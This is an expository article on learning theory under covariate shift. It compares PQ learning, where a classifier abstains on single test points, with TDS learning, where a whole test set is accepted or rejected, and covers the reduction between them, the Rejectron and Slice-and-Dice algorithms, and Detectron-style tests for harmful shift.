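# Rejecting single test points or whole test sets: reductions and separations between PQ learning and testable learning with distribution shift

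## What does each kind of learner promise?

Under covariate shift, the inputs a classifier is used on follow a different distribution from its training inputs, but the rule that assigns correct labels stays the same. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system that learned to flag abnormal lung scans before 2019, when its training data could not include COVID-19. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee accurate labels on such data, and one response is to let the algorithm decline to answer.

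Two models in learning theory make this response precise. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced PQ learning, in which the classifier can abstain on individual inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proposed TDS learning, in which the algorithm examines a whole set of test inputs and either returns a classifier for all of them or rejects the set. Whether an algorithm of one kind yields an algorithm of the other, and with how much overhead, depends on details of the two definitions.

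### The setting and its vocabulary

P is the distribution of training inputs and Q is the distribution of test inputs. In both models, the learner receives labelled examples (x, f(x)) with x from P, and unlabelled examples from Q. The labelling rule f is unknown and is the same for P and Q. Having no labels from Q is realistic in some applications. For example, an online platform may be free to label public messages while privacy rules bar it from labelling private ones.

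Some restriction on f is necessary, so we assume that f belongs to a known *concept class* C, a set of yes-or-no functions on the inputs. The most studied class here is halfspaces. A *halfspace* labels a point x by which side of a hyperplane it lies on, given by the sign of w·x − τ for some direction w and offset τ. It is *homogeneous* if τ = 0, meaning the hyperplane passes through the origin.

The benchmark is *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), in which P and Q are the same distribution. A PAC learner takes an accuracy parameter ε and a failure parameter δ. For every f in C, with probability at least 1 − δ over its random sample, it must output a hypothesis h that mislabels a new point with probability at most ε. The natural method is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which returns the function in C that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. The amount of data ERM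 needs depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that functions in C can label in every possible way. However, ERM is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes.

PAC learning assumes the *realizable* setting, where some function in C labels all the data correctly. In *agnostic learning*, the labels may be arbitrary, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best function in C.

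The *total variation distance* between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

### Why a learner that always predicts must fail

If a learner must label every test point, one problem is that the training labels may not determine the test labels. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives a small example with homogeneous halfspaces in the plane. Let P be uniform over a unit vector u and its opposite −u, and let Q be uniform over u, −u and another such pair, v and −v. The label of u fixes the label of −u, but halfspaces that agree on u can disagree on v. There are two possible labellings of v and −v, and any prediction at either point is wrong under exactly one of them. So the errors of any classifier h on Q under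 the two labellings add up to at least 1/2, and one of them is at least 1/4. More training data would not help, because every further example is another copy of u or −u.

A classifier can also fail on inputs close to the training data. One with an error of 0.1% on P still misclassifies some inputs, and Q may put all its weight on them. An adversary needs only one such input, which it can repeat as often as it likes. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen without an adversary, when new cases cluster in a region where each looks unremarkable by itself.

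General theorems support these examples. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that learning on Q without labels from Q can be impossible under covariate shift, even if some classifier in the class has low error on both distributions. The two input distributions must also be similar in some sense. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the number of examples required grows without bound as the domain grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions relate and with a small class that fits the test task perfectly.

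Abstention gets around this, but only in combination with unlabelled data from Q. An experiment by Goldwasser and colleagues on handwritten letters illustrates why. Half of their test images were ordinary letters, and the other half were copies of a few letters that a classifier had got wrong, each copy differing from its original by one pixel. SelectiveNet, a neural network that uses only the training data to learn when to abstain, erred on the adversarial copies. A simple method trained a second model to tell training inputs from test inputs, and abstained on inputs that looked like test data. At a suitable cut-off, it had a low rejection rate on P and a low error rate on Q.

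### The PQ guarantee

A PQ learner for C takes ε and δ, labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. It outputs a hypothesis h together with a *selector* g, where g(x) = 1 means that the classifier predicts on x and g(x) = 0 means that it abstains. For every P, every Q and every f in C, with probability at least 1 − δ, the output must satisfy both of these conditions:

- **Error on Q:** for a random x from Q, the probability that g(x) = 1 and h(x) ≠ f(x) is at most ε.
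- **Rejection rate on P:** for a random x from P, the probability that g(x) = 0 is at most ε.

Kalai and Kanade state the definition in this form. The original version requires the sum of the two quantities to be at most ε, which is equivalent up to a factor of two. An efficient PQ learner must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the input dimension, if there is one.

Each condition is trivial without the other. A learner that rejects everything makes no errors, and a learner that accepts everything makes no rejections.

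It looks odd at first that the definition measures errors on Q and rejections on P, since the user presumably cares only about Q. But no learner can guarantee a low rejection rate on Q. If Q lives entirely on points whose labels the training data leave open, the only safe course is to reject nearly all of it. Measuring rejections on P still rules out the learner that rejects everything, and it gives a bound on Q that weakens only as the two distributions move apart:

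rej(Q) ≤ rej(P) + TV(P, Q),

where rej(·) is the probability that the selector abstains on a random point from the distribution in brackets. The proof takes one line. Let A be the set of points that the selector rejects. Then A is an event, so Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed the largest such difference over all events, which is TV(P, Q). Goldwasser and colleagues prove it in another way that may be more intuitive. One can draw a point from Q by first drawing a point from P and then changing it with probability TV(P, Q). If the selector rejects the result, then either it would have rejected the original point or the point changed.

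In the four-point example the bound holds with equality. A selector that keeps ±u and drops ±v rejects nothing from P and half of Q, and the total variation distance is 1/2. The bound can also be very loose. If P is uniform on [0, 1] and Q is uniform on [0, 1/2], the distance is again 1/2, so the bound allows the learner to reject about half of Q, even though the training data cover the whole test region well. A second inequality from the same paper gives a tighter bound in this case. It applies to the points where Q(x) ≤ Λ·P(x) for some constant Λ. The probability that a random point from Q is one of these and is rejected is at most Λ·rej(P), which follows from summing Q(x) over the rejected points that meet the condition and bounding each term by Λ·P(x). In the uniform example, every point satisfies the condition with Λ = 2, so a PQ learner rejects at most 2ε of Q.

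The error condition bounds the joint probability of accepting a point and getting it wrong. The error rate among accepted points is this probability divided by the acceptance rate on Q, so it can be much larger. If the selector accepts only 1% of Q and the hypothesis is wrong on all of that 1%, the joint error is 0.01, and a PQ learner with ε = 0.01 has kept its guarantee even though every label the user receives is wrong. The bound on rejections limits the error rate among accepted points when the shift is moderate. With TV(P, Q) = t, the selector accepts at least 1 − t − ε of Q, so that error rate is at most ε/(1 − t − ε). This gives no useful limit when P and Q barely overlap, but the user can estimate the acceptance rate from unlabelled test points and treat a very low one as a warning.

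The definition doesn't bound errors under P, but a small change in how the learner is run gives such a bound. Running it with accuracy ε/2 on an even mixture of P and Q, instead of on Q, keeps its error on the mixture to at most ε/2. This error is the average of its errors on P and on Q, so each of these is at most ε.

### The TDS guarantee

A TDS learner receives the same data. It outputs either "reject", or "accept" together with a hypothesis h that labels every point. In the realizable setting it must satisfy:

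- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then h mislabels a random point from Q with probability at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if Q = P, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

When a TDS learner accepts, there is no selector, so joint and conditional error are the same. But if it rejects, the user gets no labels.

Completeness is a weak requirement because it applies only when the two distributions are exactly equal. A learner may reject any other Q, however harmless. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, observe that the earlier TDS algorithms can reject an entire test set even when the total variation distance between the distributions is far smaller than ε, which is a problem in practice.

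A TDS learner could test whether Q equals P, reject if it does not, and otherwise run an ordinary PAC learner. This approach is valid, but Klivans and colleagues note that such a test needs a number of samples exponential in the dimension even in simple cases. An efficient TDS learner therefore has to check a condition weaker than equality that still guarantees low error for the class being learned.

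In PAC learning, one can reduce the failure probability δ by running the learner several times and comparing the resulting hypotheses on fresh labelled data. Here there are no labels from Q for that comparison. Klivans and colleagues show that repetition can still reduce δ, but the argument is more involved.

### When no function in the class fits

Outside the realizable setting, some quantity has to link the training labels to the test labels. The usual one is *lambda*, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any one function in the class achieves:

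λ = min over f in C of [ error of f on P + error of f on Q ].

For agnostic TDS learning, Klivans and colleagues relax soundness, typically to an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε. They also prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Suppose that P and Q have the same input distribution, that a function f in C labels the training data, and that C contains the opposite of each of its functions. The test labels may either follow f or all be reversed. The learner's data look identical in the two cases, and because the input distributions match, completeness requires it to accept in both. If the labels follow f, then λ = 0 and h must be nearly equal to f. But the same h is wrong almost everywhere if the labels are reversed, in which case λ = 1. So no guarantee can be much better than λ. They call the construction contrived, but it shows a real limitation. Nobody can compute λ without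 test labels, so acceptance in the agnostic setting certifies the error only relative to an unknown number.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider PQ learning when some function in C has error at most η on the training data and at most η on the test data, with η known. In the worst case, no learner can guarantee that the error on Q and the rejection rate on P are both below √(η/8), and their algorithm comes close to this limit. For η = 2%, the limit is 5%.

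### Which training distributions the guarantee covers

Guarantees differ in the training distributions they cover, so two theorems that halfspaces are "efficiently PQ learnable" can mean quite different things. A *distribution-free* guarantee holds for every training distribution P, while a *distribution-specific* guarantee holds only when P is a named distribution, such as the standard Gaussian. Neither kind assumes anything about the test distribution Q.

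In the original definitions, Goldwasser and colleagues require their guarantee for every P, whereas Klivans and colleagues fix P in advance. Fixing P lets an algorithm designer use its properties. Under a Gaussian, for example, two homogeneous halfspaces that rarely disagree must point in nearly the same direction, so a hypothesis with low training error reveals the approximate direction of the true halfspace. Under an arbitrary P, low training error need not reveal this direction. In the four-point example, a hypothesis with no training error may be badly wrong about v.

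For arbitrary P, the difficulty is mostly computational. Kalai and Kanade point out that, ignoring running time, PAC, agnostic and PQ learning all need a number of examples that depends polynomially on the VC dimension. They show that PQ learning is equivalent to reliable learning, which means learning with noisy labels while making almost no errors of one chosen kind. This places the running time of PQ learning somewhere between that of PAC and agnostic learning.

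The same distinction matters for conversions between the two models, which may need to run a given learner on only part of the input space, with P restricted to that part. A distribution-free learner keeps its guarantee there, but a learner for Gaussian data loses it because a Gaussian restricted to a region is no longer Gaussian. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that PQ and TDS learning are equivalent for arbitrary P, but for this reason the result does not automatically carry over to a fixed P.

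### A threshold on a line

Consider the class of thresholds on a line, where f(x) = 1 if x ≥ θ and 0 otherwise, for an unknown θ. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [0, 2]. Half of Q's weight lies where there are no training data, and TV(P, Q) = 1/2.

Suppose first that θ = 0.4. The training data then contain both labels, and θ must lie in the gap between the largest point with label 0 and the smallest point with label 1. With n training examples, this gap has a width of order 1/n. Every point above the gap has label 1, so the labels on (1, 2] are certain even though no training points fall there. With enough data, a PQ learner may accept every point and a TDS learner may accept the test set, but both definitions also allow unnecessary rejections. The PQ learner may abstain on all of (1, 2] because P gives that interval no weight, so rejections there don't count against it. The TDS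 learner may reject the test set because Q differs from P.

Now suppose that every training label is 0, as happens whenever θ is 1 or more. The training data are then consistent with both θ = 1, under which the points in (1, 2] have label 1, and θ = 3, under which they have label 0. Take ε = 0.01. The PQ learner mislabels any point it accepts in (1, 2] under one of these two values of θ, and its error under each may be at most 0.01. So, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the selector accepts at most 0.02 of Q's weight there, which is 4% of the interval's length. On [0, 1] it must accept at least 99% of the length. Its rejection rate on Q is therefore between 48% and 50.5%, just under the general bound of 51%.

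The TDS learner faces the same ambiguity but cannot reject only the points in (1, 2]. Whatever h predicts there, its errors under θ = 1 and θ = 3 add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4. For any ε below 1/4, the learner must therefore reject the whole test set, except with probability at most 2δ, which leaves even the half of the test points in [0, 1] unlabelled. If the user can tolerate an error of slightly more than 1/4, the learner can accept, because a hypothesis with its threshold at 1.5 is wrong on at most a quarter of Q for every θ from 1 upwards. If the test data had instead come from [0, 1], so that Q = P, the learner would have to accept with probability at least 1 − δ, and could safely label everything 0.

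The same difficulty arises without the wider interval, in the earlier example with θ = 0.4, if Q is uniform on a stretch of width s just above 0.4 and s is much smaller than 1/n. Most likely no training point falls in the stretch, in which case the learner cannot tell from the training data whether θ lies below or above it. A hypothesis with excellent accuracy on P can then be wrong on all of Q. The learner can detect the problem because the unlabelled test points are concentrated in a gap between training points. A PQ learner can abstain on the stretch, which adds only s to its rejection rate on P but rejects essentially all of Q, while a TDS learner has to reject the whole test set.

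## How does a learner that rejects single points give one that judges whole test sets?

In the threshold examples, whenever a TDS learner had to reject the test set, a PQ selector had to abstain on at least about half of it. This suggests that we can turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner by counting how often its selector abstains on test data and rejecting the whole set if the count is too high. In an appendix to the paper that introduced TDS learning, Klivans and colleagues prove that this works.

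### The algorithm and its proof

Given a PQ learner for a class C and target parameters ε and δ, the TDS learner does the following:

1. Split the unlabelled test sample into X₁, which is as large as the PQ learner requires, and a held-out part X₂ of m points, where m is a constant times log(1/δ)/ε².
2. Run the PQ learner with accuracy ε/4 on the labelled training data and X₁. It outputs a hypothesis h and a selector g.
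3. Compute r, the fraction of points in X₂ on which g abstains. If r > ε/3, reject the test set.
4. Otherwise accept, and output h without g.

The held-out part X₂ is needed because the PQ learner chose g after seeing X₁, so g may abstain less often on X₁ than on fresh points from Q. The points in X₂ had no influence on g, so once g is fixed, r is an average of m independent yes-or-no outcomes, each of which is yes with probability rej(Q). By Hoeffding's inequality, r exceeds rej(Q) by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²), and the same bound holds for falling short by t or more.

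Either the PQ learner can fail or r can be a poor estimate. The appendix gives the PQ learner the full failure probability δ, which leaves none for a poor estimate, so it is cleaner to allow δ/2 for each.

**Soundness.** Suppose that the PQ learner succeeds, that r is at most ε/3 below rej(Q), and that the algorithm accepts. Acceptance means r ≤ ε/3, so rej(Q) ≤ 2ε/3. Whenever h mislabels a point, g either abstains on that point or accepts it. Hence

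Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ Pr[g(x) = 0] + Pr[g(x) = 1 and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ 2ε/3 + ε/4 = 11ε/12,

where x is a random point from Q. This is below ε. The estimate is bad enough to spoil the argument with probability at most exp(−2mε²/9), which is at most δ/2 once m ≥ 4.5·ln(2/δ)/ε².

**Completeness.** Suppose Q = P and the PQ learner succeeds. Its rejection rate on P, and therefore on Q, is at most ε/4. The algorithm then rejects only if r exceeds rej(Q) by more than ε/3 − ε/4 = ε/12. This happens with probability at most exp(−mε²/72), which is at most δ/2 when m ≥ 72·ln(2/δ)/ε².

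Only the completeness half uses the PQ learner's limit on rejections from P.

The proof also works when no function in the class fits the labels perfectly. Suppose a PQ learner rejects at most a fraction s of P whatever the labels are, and a point drawn from Q is both accepted and misclassified with probability at most E. Then the same steps, with the threshold set slightly above s, give a TDS learner with error at most E + s plus an allowance for sampling error.

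### The calculation for one value of ε

For ε = 0.12 and δ = 0.05, the PQ learner runs with accuracy 0.03 and failure probability 0.025. The algorithm rejects if g abstains on more than 4% of the held-out points. If it accepts, g abstains on at most 8% of Q and h is wrong on at most another 3%, for a total of at most 11%.

Soundness requires 4.5 × ln(40)/0.0144, or 1,153, held-out points. Completeness requires 18,445, because a true abstention rate of 3% must be unlikely to produce an observed rate above 4%. With 18,445 points, the algorithm rejects the test set if the learner abstains on at least 738 of them.

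Much of this sample requirement comes from where the threshold is set. Moving it from ε/3 to ε/2 leaves a margin of ε/4 on both sides. The final error is then at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε, and 2,050 held-out points are enough. Keeping the original threshold but using a Chernoff bound, which exploits the rarity of abstentions, reduces the requirement to 3,320 points and makes it grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². None of this matters for an asymptotic theorem, but a hospital with a few hundred new patients could not use the test at these settings.

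### Why P can stay fixed

The reduction calls the PQ learner once, on samples from the original P and Q, without reweighting the training data, changing any labels or restricting attention to a region. The PQ learner's guarantee therefore needs to hold only for that P. For example, a PQ learner that works only for Gaussian training data gives a TDS learner for Gaussian training data. Klivans and colleagues point this out, although they state the result for arbitrary P.

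A second route to TDS learning, by contrast, starts from a reliable learner, converts it into a PQ learner using Kalai and Kanade's method, and then applies the reduction above. The first conversion changes the distribution of the examples, so the reliable learner must work for every distribution. Some classes have such a learner, such as parities (functions that indicate whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd), and therefore also have an efficient TDS learner.

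### Lower bounds carry over to PQ learning

By contraposition, the reduction turns any lower bound for TDS learning into one for PQ learning. Suppose that every TDS learner for C under P, with ε = 0.12 and δ = 0.05, needs at least N test points. Then every PQ learner for C under P, with accuracy 0.03 and failure probability 0.025, needs at least N − 18,445 test points. If one needed fewer, the reduction would produce a TDS learner that needs fewer than N. The number subtracted does not depend on the dimension of the data, so a bound that is exponential in the dimension, like the one Klivans and colleagues prove for convex sets under a Gaussian, carries over almost unchanged.

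Bounds on running time transfer in the same way if the selector g is fast to evaluate. The TDS learner has to evaluate g on every held-out point, so the bound doesn't rule out a PQ learner that trains quickly but outputs a very slow g.

The argument also covers *statistical query* algorithms, which see the data only through approximate averages. The reduction adds only an estimate of how often g abstains on Q to a PQ learner, and this estimate is itself an approximate average. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, proved the first statistical query lower bounds specific to TDS learning, and these bounds therefore apply to PQ learning too.

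That paper describes PQ learning as "formally shown to be harder than TDS learning", but the reduction proves only that it is at least as hard. The reduction therefore does not turn a lower bound for PQ learning into one for TDS learning. According to the 2026 equivalence paper by Klivans and colleagues, nothing stronger was known until then about how the two models relate, and it was open whether halfspaces have an efficient TDS learner for arbitrary P.

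### What a single verdict leaves out

The selector affects the verdict only through the average r. With ε = 0.12, the algorithm rejects a test set whether g abstains on 6% of the held-out points or 60%. In the 6% case, a PQ user would still have labels for roughly 94% of the test points, with at most about 3% of those labels wrong, while the TDS user gets no labels.

The reduction also loses information when it accepts a test set. If g abstains on 3% of the held-out points, the algorithm accepts and h labels everything, including the points that g would have left out. The PQ guarantee does not cover h on those points, so the soundness proof counts all of them as errors. The overall error is still below 12%, but the user no longer knows where the errors are likely to be. If those points all belong to one kind of patient, h may be wrong about every such patient in an accepted test set.

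An implementation could return g along with the verdict, but the definition of TDS learning doesn't require it. The verdict alone isn't enough to reconstruct g, because very different sets of suspicious points can produce the same r.

### Detectron: a practical test built on the same idea

Applied researchers had built a test of this general kind before TDS learning was defined. Rejectron, the PQ algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, searches for classifiers that agree with a baseline classifier on the training data but contradict it on test points. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, considered Rejectron impractical because it handles only two classes, relies on exact empirical risk minimisation over a dataset whose size is the square of the training set's, and has no safeguard against overfitting. They adapted the idea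 into a test called Detectron, which raises an alarm when a deployed classifier f may no longer be reliable.

Detectron trains a new classifier of the same type as f to predict correctly on the training data and disagree with f on the unlabelled test points. Each disagreement has weight 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of test points. With n = 50, disagreeing on all 50 points counts for 50/51, less than getting one more training point right. So the new classifier should disagree only where it can do so without getting more training points wrong. For problems with more than two classes, the loss on a test point is the average of −log p(c) over every class c except the one f chose, where p(c) is the probability that the new classifier gives to c. Minimising this loss spreads the probability evenly over those other classes.

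Detectron then removes the points on which the new classifier disagreed with f and trains another on the rest, up to five classifiers in total. The test statistic is the share of test points on which at least one of these classifiers disagreed with f. To estimate this share without shift, Detectron repeats the procedure 100 times on fresh samples of n points from P. It raises an alarm if the share on the real test set is above the 95th percentile of these calibration runs. A second version compares the entropy of the averaged predictions, which measures their uncertainty, instead of counting disagreements.

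Like the reduction, Detectron compares the share of doubtful points with a threshold. But it measures disagreement on the same points it trained on, because splitting a test set of ten would leave too little data. The calibration runs do the same on samples from P, which keeps the comparison fair. Much like completeness, calibration limits false alarms when Q = P, here to a rate of about 5%. Detectron has no counterpart to soundness, so the absence of an alarm does not bound the error of f on Q.

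Ginsberg and colleagues tried it on three shifts that are known to reduce accuracy:

- from the CIFAR-10 image collection to CIFAR-10.1, a later collection made to resemble it;
- between hospitals in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer that has spread;
- between patient databases in the UCI Heart Disease data. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, reports that a simple network's AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.42 here, where 0.5 is chance.

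For each shift and sample size, they drew 100 random test sets. The table gives the share of these sets in which each method detected the shift, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The "best other" row shows the highest share among seven competing methods in each column.

| Shift | Method | 10 points | 20 points | 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 54% | 83% |
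| | Detectron, entropy | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Best other | 33% | 52% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| | Detectron, entropy | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Best other | 42% | 62% | 89% |
| Heart Disease | Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| | Detectron, entropy | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Best other | 15% | 51% | 98% |

The Camelyon17 result with ten images is the most striking. On CIFAR-10.1 with 10 or 20 images, Detectron's lead is within the standard error of about five percentage points. On the heart disease data, Detectron and one competitor used boosted decision trees while the other competitors used a small neural network, so the results are not fully comparable.

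The test depends heavily on how flexible the classifiers are. In a toy example from Ginsberg's thesis with a quadratic true boundary, linear classifiers fail to disagree on either a near or a distant shift, quadratic ones disagree only on the distant one, and more flexible ones disagree on both. Training for too long has a similar effect, because the new classifiers eventually disagree on every point, whether it comes from P or Q, which makes the test useless.

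### Later comparisons

The main criticism since then comes from *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), which confirms that Detectron is good at detecting harmful shifts but constructs a harmless shift on which it raises a false alarm. The original classifier is still right on the new data, but another classifier fits the training data equally well and disagrees with it on those new data. A PQ learner would also have reason to abstain here, since the training data do not determine the new labels.

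Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, objected that Detectron needs the training data and further training after deployment. Their method, D3M, avoids both by sampling alternative predictions from a probabilistic last layer. On the same three datasets, D3M detected more shifts than the disagreement version of Detectron in three of the nine settings. However, D3M ran at a false-alarm level of 10%, while the Detectron figures it was compared with match the 2022 results at 5%. The comparison also omits the entropy version of Detectron, which beats D3M in eight of the nine settings.

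*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) later replaced the loss function as well, with one that detected shifts better on a five-class version of the heart disease data, at 10, 20 and 50 test points with 500 repetitions each. The two losses are equivalent when there are only two classes.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest method in this line, CALD, which is designed for pretrained models that classify tabular data without retraining. CALD uses Detectron's disagreement loss but measures how well the altered model still fits some labelled points from P. A good fit suggests a shift, because the model could disagree on the test batch while still fitting the points from P. With the better of two underlying models, CALD detected at least 99% of shifted batches on six of seven datasets with harmful shifts. The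 paper compared CALD with 15 other methods, but not with Detectron.

CALD still raises false alarms on harmless shifts. On a hospital readmission dataset where accuracy rose slightly after the shift, it raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches with either model. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a monitor of this kind cannot avoid such errors entirely, because the change in accuracy depends only on how much probability moves into or out of the region where the model is wrong, and locating that region requires labels.

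## How hard is it to reject single points when the training data are arbitrary?

The reduction from PQ to TDS learning requires a PQ learner. If running time doesn't matter, Rejectron is one for every class of finite VC dimension and for every P and Q. Goldwasser and colleagues developed this algorithm, which later inspired Detectron. But Rejectron relies on exact ERM, which is intractable for many classes. Kalai and Kanade therefore asked how much computation PQ learning needs, and found that it needs as much as reliable learning, up to polynomial factors.

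### How Rejectron works

Rejectron takes n labelled points from P, n unlabelled points from Q and an error parameter ε. It first runs ERM on the training data to get a hypothesis h. In the realizable setting h makes no training mistakes, but other functions in the class C may fit the training data equally well, and the true labelling rule f is one of them. Rejectron searches for functions of this kind that contradict h on many test points:

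1. Let S be the set of points that Rejectron has not yet rejected. At the start, S contains everything.
2. Give each function c in C a score: the fraction of test points that lie in S and on which c and h disagree, minus n + 1 times the fraction of training points on which they disagree. Find the function with the highest score.
3. If this score is at most ε, stop, and abstain on everything outside S. Otherwise remove from S every point on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

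The weight n + 1 ensures that the function with the highest score agrees with h on every training point. One disagreement on a training point lowers the score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than 1, while disagreements on test points can raise it by at most 1. Any function that disagrees with h on a training point therefore scores below 0, which is the score of h itself.

A single ERM call finds the function with the highest score. Rejectron builds a dataset from n + 1 copies of each training point, labeled h(x), and one copy of each test point in S, labeled 1 − h(x). The number of mistakes that a function c makes on this dataset equals the number of test points in S minus n times the score of c, so the function with the fewest mistakes has the highest score. The dataset has up to n(n + 2) examples, the quadratic size that Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan objected to, but an ERM solver that accepts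 weights needs only 2n. Every round before the last removes more than a fraction ε of the test points from S, so Rejectron removes points at most 1/ε times.

In the earlier threshold example, P is uniform on [0, 1], Q is uniform on [0, 2], and every training label is 0. Suppose h labels everything 0. In the first round, the best function puts its threshold just above the largest training point. It agrees with h on all the training data and disagrees on about half of the test points, so Rejectron rejects everything above that threshold. In the second round, any function that disagrees with h on a remaining test point also disagrees with it on the largest training point, so no score exceeds 0 and Rejectron stops.

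### Why Rejectron makes few errors and few rejections

When Rejectron stops, at most a fraction ε of the test points are both in S and misclassified by h. This holds because f is always among the candidates. Since f agrees with h on the training data, its score is the fraction of test points that are still in S and that h gets wrong, and the loop continues as long as this score exceeds ε.

For rejections, the starting point is that Rejectron never rejects a training point. This proves little by itself, since a selector could accept the n training points and nothing else. But the region that Rejectron rejects depends only on h and at most 1/ε other functions from C, so it can't have an arbitrary shape. Sauer's lemma limits how many ways a class of VC dimension d can label a finite set, and it implies that T + 1 functions from C can label 2n points in at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) ways. If a region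 from such a limited family contains none of n random points from P, it is unlikely to have much weight under P. Goldwasser and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

rej(P) ≤ (2/n) · [(2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(2/δ)].

A smaller ε allows fewer errors but more rounds, and so more rejections. To balance them, Goldwasser and colleagues run Rejectron with

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n,

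and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on P is at most ε*. For homogeneous halfspaces in ten dimensions (d = 10), with δ = 0.05 and a million points from each distribution, these bounds are 6.8% and 3.4%. With 10,000 points they are 57% and 29%, which is nearly useless.

In ordinary PAC learning the error shrinks roughly as d/n, much faster than √(d/n). But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the expected sum of error and rejection rate is at least a constant times √(d/n), no matter how many unlabelled test points the learner has. Keeping this sum below ε for these classes therefore takes on the order of d/ε² labelled examples.

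The square root comes from having to reject points that are rare under P but common under Q. Suppose 100 points each have probability 0.01% under P, one further point has the remaining 99%, and Q is uniform on the 100. Let C contain the functions that assign label 1 to at most one of the 100 points and label 0 to everything else, so that d = 1. A sample of 10,000 training points will contain about 63 of the 100. If all of them have label 0, a point with label 1 may still be among the other 37. Rejecting all 37 gives a rejection rate of 0.37% under P, while accepting them all with label 0 risks an error on 1% of Q. If Q were equal to P, the same mistake would be an error on only 0.01% of Q.

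Rejectron also works against an adversary who knows P, f, h and the training data. The adversary starts with n test points drawn from P and replaces any number of them with arbitrary points. With a slightly different ε*, still of order √(d/n) up to logarithms, Rejectron accepts and mislabels at most a fraction ε* of the altered test set. Its selector would also reject at most a fraction ε* of the original points, so it rejects few of the points the adversary leaves unchanged.

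Goldwasser and colleagues describe a variant, URejectron, that chooses the rejection region without any labels. In each round, it searches for two functions in C that agree on the training points and disagree on many test points. The guarantee is nearly the same, and the selector works with any separately trained classifier that fits the training data. However, URejectron needs ERM for the larger class of disagreements between pairs of functions in C, and it may reject points whose labels the training data determine.

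The learner can also handle random noise in the training labels if each label is wrong with probability at most some η below 1/2. It can use extra labelled examples, of order dn²/(δ²(1 − 2η)²) up to logarithmic factors, to find a function that very probably labels all n original training points correctly. It then runs Rejectron on those points with the corrected labels. Correcting the labels also requires ERM, so it doesn't improve the running time.

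### Reliable learning

Rejectron needs a solver that tolerates noise because its artificial dataset contains deliberately wrong labels. When it flips the labels of test points that h had labelled correctly, C may contain no function that fits the result. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm uses the fact that the chosen function must fit every training point and may err only on test points.

It uses reliable learning, which Kalai, Kanade and Mansour had introduced for applications where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, and which involves no distribution shift. The data are labelled points (x, y) from any distribution D, and the labels needn't follow any function in C. A false positive is a point with h(x) = 1 and y = 0, and a false negative is a point with h(x) = 0 and y = 1. Among the functions in C that have no false positives, let opt₊ be the lowest false negative rate. A *positive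 reliable learner* must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with

- a false positive rate of at most ε, and
- a false negative rate of at most opt₊ + ε.

The class has to contain the constant function 0, so that at least one function has no false positives. A negative reliable learner does the same as a positive one, with the labels exchanged. A class is reliably learnable if it has both kinds of learner.

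Reliable learning is no harder than agnostic learning. One can give the examples with label 0 a much larger weight and then run an agnostic learner on the reweighted data. Each false positive then adds so much to the weighted error that the learner has to avoid nearly all of them. For practical use, Kalai and Kanade suggest training an off-the-shelf classifier on the reweighted data, or assigning label 1 only to the points on which a classifier is most confident.

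### Slice-and-Dice

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, turns reliable learners for C into a PQ learner. It first learns a hypothesis h from the labelled training data. A reliable learner can do this step because, without noise, opt₊ is 0 and the reliable learner works as an ordinary PAC learner. The final classifier either agrees with h or abstains.

The *slicing* step divides the input space into the points that h labels 0 and the points that h labels 1. The *dicing* step then handles each slice separately. In the slice with h(x) = 0, the danger is a test point whose true label is 1. To find such points, the algorithm sets M = (2/ε) · ln(1/ε) and proceeds as follows:

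1. If the slice has probability less than ε under P, reject the whole slice and stop.
2. Build a dataset. Half of it consists of training points from the slice, with their true labels. The other half consists of test points from the part of the slice not yet rejected, all with the label 1.
3. Run the positive reliable learner on this dataset with accuracy ε/(2M), to get a function c.
4. If c labels fewer than a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test points 1, stop. Otherwise, reject all points in the slice that c labels 1. If the part that is left has probability above ε under Q, return to step 2.

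In the slice with h(x) = 1, the algorithm swaps the labels. It labels the test points 0, runs the negative reliable learner, and rejects the points that c labels 0.

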